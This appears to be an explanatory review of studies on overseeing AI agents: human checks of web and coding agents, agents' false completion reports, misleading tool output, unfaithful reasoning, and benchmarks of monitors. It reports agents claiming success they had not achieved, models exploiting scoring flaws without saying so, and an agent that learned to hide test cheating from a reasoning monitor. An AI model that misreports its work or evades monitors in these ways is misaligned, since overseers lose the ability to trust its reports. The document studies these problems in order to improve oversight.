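A wrong run can follow the same outline as a correct one. One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that had high ratings on TripAdvisor and recommendations from at least three people with children. A sensible plan is to list some hikes, read the reviews of each, and keep those that qualify. The agent returned two hikes, only one of which was among the four in the official answer. An overview of the steps can show that the agent left one out, and one participant rejected an answer because the agent hadn't checked whether the reviewers had children. But a flowchart of the steps doesn't show whether the agent misread a rating,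 because the steps are the same either way.

The formula for a check implies that a reasonable-looking process is good evidence of a correct run only if wrong runs seldom have one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the process looks reasonable in 95% of correct runs and 85% of wrong ones, and that the agent is right 80% of the time. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the odds that the agent is right from 4 to about 4.5 (4 × 0.95 / 0.85), and the probability from 80% to only 82%.

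Other participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see some evidence for every requirement they thought of. One complained that the citations led people only to sources the agent had used, so they couldn't compare these with sources it had passed over. The checklist had an advantage here because it also listed what the agent had failed to find. A participant who noticed this said that the other two summaries gave an impression of unjustified confidence.

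### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace. People could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that its status was unknown, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. In one wrong answer, the agent reported that annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art would save a group $195; the correct figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes per run and could search the web.

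| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report averages that imply the counts in the second and third rows, but not the counts themselves. People caught as many errors with the ordinary trace as with the new display. The small rise in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they had the ordinary trace.

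With so few participants, even the clearest results are uncertain. The new display's effect on accuracy was g = 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. People who caught an error did so faster with it (g = −0.65), but the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so this could be chance. The rise in confidence in missed errors (g = 0.85) has an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

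If the pattern is real, the new display made people's confidence ratings less useful to an auditor looking for doubtful approvals. With the ordinary trace, people were on average 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but with the new display this difference disappeared.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added one by hand to each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even when they knew the record was false. If an agent invented a child fare and recorded that it had found one, the tick beside "child fare found" would look like the result of an inspection but contain no more information than the agent's own sentence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks raised confidence, though they did not test the display without them.

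Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Such checks provide little evidence about whether the agent made a wrong assumption.

The experiment may have hidden a benefit of the new display. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which would make the two displays perform more alike. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. They would then depend more on the display, whether it helped or misled them.

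### Evidence that people can interact with

A tick based on the agent's claim is weak evidence, and a designer could instead take the overseer back to the website. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system that does this. The researchers first examined 96 web-agent runs, which averaged 12 steps across 5 pages. Only about 3 steps per run mattered for tracing or verifying the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

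HANSEL uses a language model to select the pages the agent's answer depended on. It then reopens them as live web pages, with the same filters, search terms and scroll position, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user can see the wrong location in the search box, change it to Detroit, and get a new list without setting the filters again.

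Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary interface for another four. The ordinary interface showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces gave access to the full trace. The agent was wrong on half the tasks, and participants could correct its answers.

When people reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They also rated their effort at 2.9 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.4 without it. Screen recordings help explain the difference. With the ordinary interface, people often repeated the agent's searches in a separate browser. With HANSEL, they completed half of the successful checks without leaving the program.

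The gain in accuracy was small and could easily be due to chance. People gave the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. On tasks the agent had got wrong, they were right in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference on those tasks runs from −18 to 32 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

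Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.0 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues report this for all tasks together, so it isn't clear how much of the rise was false confidence in wrong answers. They saw some participants check only that the agent had taken the expected actions, without asking whether those actions were correct. These participants judged the process by whether it looked reasonable, much like those who relied on the flowchart.

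A live page is better evidence than a tick because the website's owner controls the page's content. But the agent's account still influences which pages the overseer sees. HANSEL's language model found 86% of the pages that two researchers had marked as evidence, and about a fifth of the pages it selected were not evidence by their standard. It also sometimes mistook reasoning for text on the page. Because the pages are live, a price may have changed since the agent saw it.

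An empty display can also be informative. In one run, an agent was asked for the closest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from what it called domain knowledge. HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, so a user could see at once that the agent hadn't looked it up. But if HANSEL shows other pages, it's harder to notice that the agent skipped one it should have visited.

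Saving 40 seconds is useful even if accuracy stays the same. The maze experiments suggested that people check when the benefit exceeds the effort, so more people may check if checking takes less effort. Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure whether this happens, because they asked everyone to submit a correct answer and watched them work.

### Where the checking of code breaks down

Displays can help people find existing evidence, but to check a program, the overseer often has to create evidence by running a test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how far people got in creating such evidence. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it had a defect that the test didn't catch. The researchers told participants that code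 could pass the test without meeting every requirement.

In one task, the program had to calculate how much each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds too. For a member with a $50 approved charge and a $50 refund, it gives $50 instead of zero. A test must include a refund to reveal this error. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and even a careful test of cancelled charges wouldn't, because the program handles those correctly.

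The experiment produced 71 usable cases with a silent defect. The table shows how many reached each stage.

| Stage | Cases | Why others stopped before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked beyond the automatic test | 65 | 6 relied on the automatic test |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different problem |
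| Recognized the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 could not fix it |

People fixed two more defects without making a targeted check, for a total of 28, or 39%.

By far the largest group of people who failed had made general checks, and very few failed because they didn't check at all. Some general checks were rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, which leaves the choice of test to the agent that made the mistake. Asking the agent to write tests can still help, but the person has to know what the tests cover. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the program had to treat them as equivalent. The program failed when the participant tried mixed case.

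Of the 35 people who had evidence that revealed the defect, 30 recognized it. In the meal experiment, by contrast, most people overlooked evidence that was on the screen. Someone who designs a test for refunds already knows what the result should be, which may make an error easier to recognize. For this kind of task, a clearer display of results would therefore have helped few people, but help with deciding what to test might have helped many more.

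### Confidence, skill and practice

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they gave a rating of 4 or 5. Confidence also barely varied with the difficulty of the defect. In a timetable task, the program wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Only 1 of 12 people dealt with this defect, compared with 9 of 12 for the refunds, but average confidence was 4.1 for the timetable and 4.5 for the refunds. Because success rates varied so much between defects, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

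People were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.9 points higher on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's tasks with each other, because people use such scales differently. An organization might therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked the work more carefully than usual, instead of asking how sure they are.

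People also spent longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on those they didn't. Some of that time must have gone on the repair itself, so it doesn't measure care alone. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished success from failure. Keyboard activity wasn't a good sign of careful checking either, since successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

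Skill seems to have helped people fix silent defects. People who called themselves beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This is a problem for organizations that use coding agents to let people produce software they couldn't write themselves, because those people are the least able to find its defects.

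People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, they saw how their earlier solutions had done on a fuller evaluation. Afterwards, they were no more likely to make additional checks, but their checks revealed the defect more often, and they recognized it more reliably. Their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of ordinary practice. Still, the improvement is the study's most encouraging result, because it suggests that people can learn to choose better tests.

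### Alertness after a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, people said that an obvious mistake made them start paying attention again. One said they verified more after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after the agent's code visibly failed the automatic test.

People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax, which would fit Bainbridge's concern that reliable automation makes people worse at watching it.

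The evidence for this is thin. The group with a task in between contained only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. A broader comparison found no effect, with people fixing 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% after. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty and still found a difference between the two orders, but they call the result suggestive. An organization still shouldn't assume that one publicized failure will keep its reviewers alert for long.

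### Involving people in the plan

People can also step in before the agent finishes, to correct its plan or stop a mistaken action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest trial of this, with 248 participants and an agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model by current standards. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The six tasks included booking a flight, arranging a television repair and paying $12,000 off a credit card.

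The experiment compared four arrangements, in which people could edit the plan, supervise the steps, do both or do neither. Those who supervised could approve each proposed action, give feedback on it, or replace it with another.

Involvement helped people repair faulty plans and mistaken actions, so it could improve the result. It did not help them decide when to trust that result. After each stage, He and colleagues asked whether the participant trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome, and counted the answer as calibrated in two cases:

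- the person said yes and the plan or result was right
- the person said no and it was wrong

Plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. The researchers had expected that editing a plan would make people more critical of it, as debugging does.

Involvement was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse. The new displays for web agents, by contrast, made people more confident. Perhaps people feel surer when they are given evidence than when they have to make decisions themselves. The change in confidence didn't reliably match the agent's correctness in either case, so an interface that makes people more doubtful isn't necessarily safer than one that reassures them.

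Current agents plan much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, so people would now have fewer bad plans to repair. User involvement would probably help less on average and carry more risk of damaging a good plan. Users can still supply facts the agent lacks, such as where the family lives, but these experiments provide little evidence of how valuable that is, because the task descriptions already gave the relevant details.

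### The strain of checking

An overseer who checks one run carefully may not be able to check the twentieth as well. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of an experiment by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, reports that 60 people wrote Python programs with and without an AI assistant that suggested code but was not an autonomous agent. The assistant reduced workload, saved time and made the programs more accurate, but people's stress and fatigue still rose from task to task.

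Fan and colleagues estimated the burden of checking from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and the time before the program first ran. This measure accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue. The burden may not have caused that rise, since tired programmers also make more mistakes and pause more often. The experiment covered three tasks, mostly in one session, so it can't show how reviewing an agent's code every day affects programmers.

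*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that people's workload went up when they used AI to help them understand code. This was true for short and long programs, and for novices and experienced programmers. The proposed explanation is that readers still have to understand the program, and also have to compare the AI's account with their own understanding.

The two findings are compatible because an assistant that writes code removes some of the programmer's work, while one that explains code gives the programmer an explanation to verify in addition to the code they already had to read. An overseer may experience both effects. A coding agent saves them from writing the code, but if they ask a second model to explain it, they have to check both the code and the explanation, so the explanation is useful only if it saves them more reading than it adds.

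### How far the results agree

The experiments measured different things, and none covers an overseer's whole job. The first Magentic-UI study comes closest to everyday use, because people ran the agent themselves and could change their minds, but it can't show what caused their errors. The later Magentic-UI study and the test of HANSEL isolate the effect of a display, but only for questions with a definite answer. The coding experiment shows where people fail but doesn't test a remedy.

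In all these experiments, people missed many errors even when asked to check. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants accepted 46% of the wrong answers. On tasks the agent had got wrong, participants ended with a wrong answer 32% of the time with HANSEL and 39% of the time with the ordinary interface. In the coding experiment, participants failed to fix 61% of the silent defects. These figures aren't directly comparable, since fixing a program is harder than rejecting an answer.

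An overseer's approval is therefore evidence that an agent acted correctly, but not strong evidence. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time. In the third Magentic-UI study, people with the ordinary trace accepted 22 of 24 right answers and 11 of 24 wrong ones. At those rates, approval raises the odds that a run is correct from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1 (4 × 22/11 = 8), which raises the probability from 0.80 to about 0.89. With the new display, it rises to 0.90. In the coding experiment, even if people had never rejected a correct program, approval would have raised the probability only to about 0.87.

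Across the studies, confidence was also a poor guide to whether someone had found the errors. The evidence is strongest in the coding experiment, which had the most cases. It is weakest for the claim that a better display increases false confidence, which depends on 11 missed errors with each version. Displays might still improve accuracy, since the experiments were too small to detect anything but a large improvement. Both new displays made checking faster on average.

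People probably catch fewer errors at work than in these experiments. Half of the answers in the later Magentic-UI study and in the test of HANSEL were wrong, and the participants knew that their job was to find the wrong ones. An overseer whose agent is wrong once in fifty runs has much less reason to expect an error. But people who delegate their own tasks know what they wanted and have to live with the result, which may make them more careful when the stakes are high. One programmer in the coding experiment said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

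## Tests of whether agents' reports and automated checks can be believed

The people in those experiments relied on the agent's record, as do most programs that could help them. Neither can be much more accurate than the record, so it matters how often it is wrong. Several studies from 2026 measured this by comparing agents' reports with the actual state of the world.

### Agents that report completion too early

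In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents to copy a file to a particular storage site and confirm that it had arrived. They used a live data service with independently run sites, where a copy can take time to appear after the service accepts the request. A separate program, which the agents couldn't influence, checked the file's size at the target site every three seconds. A run succeeded if the whole file arrived within 30 seconds.

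Seven models made eight attempts each, and the file arrived in time in 33 of the 56 runs. The agents reported completion in 24 of those 33 runs and in 21 of the 23 runs that failed, so a report of completion was no evidence of success in this test. Agents reported completion slightly more often after failures than after successes, though that difference could be chance.

Failing to check explains almost none of this. Before 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had read something back from the service.

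| What happened before the false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent looked at the target site and found nothing there | 6 |
| It saw that the service had accepted the copying job, and took this as arrival | 5 |
| The copy did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| It mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file | 4 |
| It read nothing back | 1 |

The late copies are the least serious, because the agents' instructions didn't include the deadline. In a follow-up, Orzechowski and his co-authors gave agents the exact target, the condition for success and the deadline. Failures fell from 23 of 56 runs to 8, but the agents still reported 6 of those 8 as complete. Agents failed a second task, deleting a file from every site, in 16 of 56 runs and reported 12 of those 16 as complete.

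Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, found a similar pattern in desktop software. They gave agents tasks in six applications, including a word processor and a map-making program, and used scripts to inspect the saved files. In 581 runs, the agent reported completion but the file failed inspection. The agent had made some kind of check in 569 of those runs, and in 416 it had independently read the file back. The study doesn't give the total number of completion reports, so readers can't calculate an error rate from these figures. But they show that a report that the agent checked its work tells an overseer little unless the overseer knows what the agent looked at.

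Some software makes an agent's work hard to check. In QGIS, a map-making program, an agent can set the angle of a fill pattern with one command, but no matching command reads the angle back. Wu and colleagues tested how much commands that inspect the file matter by forbidding an agent to use them. Its success rate on 368 tasks fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. In one task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Under the ban, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way. The ban also removed information that agents use to plan an edit, so worse checking probably accounts for only part of the drop.

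### A search tool that showed 20 of 4,772 matches

An agent can report a tool's output accurately and still mislead the user. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive held 4,772 documents matching the year 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and didn't mention the limit, so an agent could easily conclude that the archive held only 20 matching documents.

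A verifier that reads the same output will probably agree, however capable it is, because the output would have been the same if those 20 documents had been the only matches. To catch the omission, someone has to query the archive another way or read the program that produces the output.

Jeffries found other faults of this kind in the same system. One tool searched only the first million characters of a long text, but when it found nothing, its output read "Searched the FULL text". An early version of the same tool gave estimated page numbers without labeling them as estimates. Documents and page scans were numbered separately, and all but two of the document numbers were also valid numbers for unrelated scans. This overlap had caused an agent to cite the wrong item while the system was in use.

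Jeffries measured the effect by writing up each of 40 tool results in two ways, one omitting the relevant fact and the other stating it. Three language models then answered questions from each version. The table covers the 32 results he had not used to refine the grading.

| What the incomplete output left out | Unsupported answers, incomplete output | Unsupported answers, repaired output |
|---|---|---|
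| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system a number belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The 62% figure is lower partly because the grading allowed answers such as "the search found 20 documents" and counted only claims about the whole archive as errors. The repaired output sometimes included instructions for handling the new information, so the improvement may not come from the added facts alone. In the last row, the models kept using document numbers as scan numbers even when a label identified them, so missing facts are not the only reason agents misread a tool.

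Jeffries then wrote false answers himself, such as a claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and gave them to three verifier models. For the first three kinds of fault, the verifiers accepted the false answers all 90 times when they saw the incomplete output and rejected them all 90 times when they saw the repaired output.

Another test used 46 false answers written by agents. It varied the facts available to the verifiers and the question they had to answer. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted a false answer.

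| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier with access to the missing facts can still accept a false answer if it is told to check only whether the tool's output supports that answer. Someone who connects a verifier to a database therefore also needs to tell it to check whether the answer is correct. The perfect score comes from selected cases in one system, so it isn't an estimate of how well verifiers would do elsewhere.

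*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes a more general form of the problem. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent sees the same timeout whether or not the payment went through. Trying again could pay the bill twice, and stopping could leave it unpaid. No model can guarantee the right choice from the timeout alone, though a better model might guess right more often.

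When an agent can't tell whether a request succeeded, the service can let it look up what happened, or it can detect and ignore repeated requests so that the agent can safely try again. In Wang's tests with three families of language models, adding a verification step reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points, though the benefit varied strongly between models. Tools designed to make repeated or outdated requests safe reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points.

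Developers can also look for misleading output before an agent relies on it. Jeffries wrote a prompt that tells a coding agent to compare what each tool does with the text it prints. It found faults in two well-known open-source agent systems, and the developers of one have accepted his correction. He already knew the defects in his own system when he wrote the prompt, and nobody has measured how many faults it misses.

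### Whether stated reasons are faithful

The record contains the agent's stated reasons as well as tool output. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one version, they preceded each question with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose A, and such manipulations lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the answers. Of 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned the bias.

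Developers have since trained newer models to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The team also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

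Reasoning that isn't fully faithful can still be useful to a monitor. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor caught 95% of a coding agent's attempts to cheat its tests when it could read the agent's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. Elaborate cheating probably tends to show up in the reasoning because it takes planning, whereas a model can follow a hint without working anything out. But when the researchers also trained the agent to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

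Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that most leading models were fairly easy, though not perfectly easy, to monitor, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. In September 2026, the company said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, is harder to monitor. Detection rates from earlier models may therefore be too high for Astra.

Acting on a suspicious statement in an agent's reasoning is much safer than being reassured by the absence of one. Suppose an improper influence affects one answer in five, and the agent mentions it in its reasoning for 25% of the affected answers and never for the others. Finding no mention raises the probability that an answer is free of the influence from 80% to 84% (the odds rise from 4 to 4 / 0.75 ≈ 5.3).

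### Agents that check their own work

A coding agent can test its solution by running it, which gives better evidence than the agent's stated reasons. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how well ten agents did this on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

The researchers used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and to classify the result of the agent's later checks. To learn whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it, they replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official test. They could then compare the agent's verdict on its first solution with the official one.

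The agents checked their work in 99.5% of these runs. When a check reported an error, there nearly always was one, with 93% of such reports correct on average. But the checks detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and the agents went on to repair only 49% of the errors they had detected. Multiplying these averages gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 wrong solutions:

| Result of the agent's own checks | Solutions |
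|---|---|
| The agent missed the error | 39 |
| It detected the error but didn't repair it | 31 |
| It detected and repaired the error | 30 |

Checking was still well worth doing, because the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

A check that found nothing wrong was much less reassuring. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, partly because most first solutions were wrong. The checks passed 90% of correct solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.3. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, and whose checks are equally good, a pass would raise the probability of a correct solution to about 90%. A pass is useful evidence, about as strong as the approval of participants who spent five minutes on a web agent's run, although the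 tasks were very different.

The missed errors may have a common cause. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so its incorrect program will pass. Running more of the agent's own tests then adds little evidence that the program is correct, because those tests probably share the misunderstanding.

Repair rates varied from 24% to 76% between agents, and agents with higher rates also did better overall. Luo and colleagues tried to teach weaker models to check and repair by having a stronger model take over after each weaker model produced a solution. Training on these demonstrations raised success rates on the benchmark by about 10 to 17 percentage points. These gains are in completed tasks, so they don't show how much more an overseer could rely on a pass.

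### Judges inside and outside the agent's account

A separate judge avoids some of these shared mistakes, but it may still have only the agent's account as evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot experiment that kept the agent the same and changed the evidence used to judge it. The agent repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more users. After each edit, a simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up.

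The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit:

- Relying on the agent's claim meant keeping every edit. Later edits undid some of the earlier gains, and sign-ups ended 19% below their best level.
- A stronger model read the complete pages, the changes and its own past verdicts, with instructions to be critical. Of the edits it accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.
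- The third method kept an edit only if the simulator showed more sign-ups. It could make no mistakes by this standard, because the standard was the simulator.

In the control task, the finished work itself showed whether it met the requirements. The same judge accepted no failed edits as progress on this task, and its disadvantage relative to outside measurement nearly disappeared. So the judge's difficulty on the first task was probably not due to a general inability to evaluate the agent's work.

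Park and Choi conclude that a judge needs access to the world when success can't be read from the record. Their experiment supports a slightly different point, that a judge could do well without any new measurement if it knew the rule connecting features of the pages to users' behaviour. The simulator calculated sign-ups from features such as the pages' size and the number of steps. The judge had read those pages but didn't know the rule. A judge of a real website is in much the same position, because nobody knows the rule well enough to predict sign-ups from the page alone.

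Orzechowski and colleagues compared the same kinds of evidence on their storage service, where success depended on facts that might not be in the transcript. They ran the copying task both normally and with an added delay that made every copy late. The table shows how often each method led to the wrong decision.

| Basis for accepting the task as complete | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Delayed copies accepted (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
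|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No failed call or system alarm | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A language model's reading of the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

System alarms helped little because the service was healthy and accepted the calls even when the file didn't arrive. The model that read the transcript accepted almost no failed actions, but it also didn't accept 20 of the 33 successful copies or any of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the service once worked very well for copying but badly for deletion, so direct access isn't enough if the check happens at the wrong moment or looks for the wrong thing.

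In a further set of runs, a separate program watched the service until the deadline and released the agent's report only if the required condition held. Otherwise, the system waited or had the agent try again. The system accepted 109 of 112 copying tasks as complete, and later observations contradicted none of those 109. This procedure added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the two models with billing records. It guarantees only that the written condition held. The program compared file sizes, so a corrupted copy of the right size would pass.

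### Silent changes in AgentMonBench

Silent defects are a harder test for monitors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests monitors on such defects. One part, SilentSwap, contains 100 software projects with five silent changes in each. A typical change would replace a rule that accepts only exact matches with one that also accepts answers of similar meaning.

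The researchers used language models to plant the changes, then used programs to confirm that each one altered the software's behaviour without making the project's existing tests fail. A model chose a behaviour described in the project's documentation, altered the code that produced it, and wrote a special test for that behaviour. The existing tests had to pass before and after the change, while the special test had to pass before and fail after. The existing tests also had to pass with all five changes in place. Each special test had to fail when its own change was present and pass when only the other four were. Human reviewers then checked the descriptions of the changes.

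The monitors had to identify the five changes from the documentation and the altered code, without seeing the special tests. They also had the exact number of changes, which an overseer would not have.

The score for understanding the changes is easy to mistake for the share of changes a monitor described correctly. A monitor earned 1 on a project if it correctly described all five changes, 0.5 if it described four, and 0 if it described three or fewer. A monitor that correctly described three changes in every project would therefore score 0, despite describing 60% of them. A score of 0.6 could mean that it described all five in 20 projects and four in each of the other 80. A separate score measures how closely the lines of code the monitor identified overlapped with the lines that had changed.

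FeedbackTrace, another part of AgentMonBench, uses 100 real conversations in which a programmer objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to find the decision that prompted it. The last column below gives the share of conversations in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

Each monitor worked once from the raw material and once with the evidence organized by a program. For code, the program groups each operation with its conditions and results, links related parts, and places them beside the matching documentation passages. The program uses no language model and adds no facts. Each cell gives the score from raw material, then the score with organized evidence.

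| Monitor | Understanding the changes | Locating the changes | Evidence for the later objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 53% → 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 54% → 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 55% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 48% → 60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.26 → 0.49 | 54% → 60% |
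| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 34% → 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 55% → 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 51% → 57% |

Organizing the evidence helped every monitor locate the changes, but it helped them much less in understanding those changes. Finding the right lines is a separate skill from recognizing what is wrong with them, as it was for the people who produced evidence of a defect and then misread it.

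The ranking of the models is less informative because Sun and colleagues ran six of the monitors with extended reasoning switched off and the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with a low amount of it. Those two scored highest on understanding the changes. All eight models might score higher with more reasoning.

Longer records were harder to monitor, although they are where overseers most need a monitor. In the conversations, the share with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest third, averaged over three monitors working from raw material.

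A third part, SpecGAP, tests for something closer to the aquarium agent's assumption about residency. The researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation but left the code unchanged, so the code contained choices nobody appeared to have asked for. Monitors had to find these choices and suggest a question for the user. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed choices and irrelevant findings. The best score was 0.56, from Kimi K3 with organized evidence, and the lowest score with raw material was 0.12. Even good monitors would miss many assumptions that a user might want to know about.

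### False alarms

An overseer with little time also needs a monitor that doesn't raise false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested three monitors on 50 cases that contained something worth reporting and 50 that didn't. In the test for silent changes to projects, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm for 72% of the altered projects and 24% of the unaltered ones. With organized evidence, these figures were 76% and 12%.

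If one project in five contained such changes, an alarm from GLM-5.3 would raise the probability of a problem from 20% to 43% with raw material and to 61% with organized evidence. No alarm would raise the probability that the project is sound from 80% to 92% with raw material and to 94% with organized evidence. These figures probably overstate the monitor's accuracy, because each altered project contained five changes, and a single change would be easier to miss.

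An alarm from GPT-5.6 Luna is weak evidence of a problem. On the real conversations, with organized evidence, Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the cases that warranted one and 84% of those that didn't. By the same calculation, its alarm raises the probability of a problem from 20% to only 22%. Luna would still rank first of the three if an overseer compared only their detection rates.

### What a monitor's verdict adds

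A monitor's verdict is most useful when the monitor has access to information that the agent's account omits or gets wrong. For example, a program that measures a transferred file at its destination provides new evidence about whether the file arrived, however persuasive the agent's report is. A monitor that only rereads the record can help only by catching what the overseer would have missed in it. An overseer should therefore find out what the monitor could inspect and what question it had to answer before giving weight to its approval.

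But overseers miss much of what is in the record, so rereading it can still help. Some of the false completion reports on the storage service came after the agent had found nothing at the target. The model that read those transcripts accepted none of the 23 failures, but its drawback was that it accepted only 13 of the 33 successful copies. With so few failures, its true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 12%. Even at that rate, its approval would raise the probability of success from 80% to about 93%.

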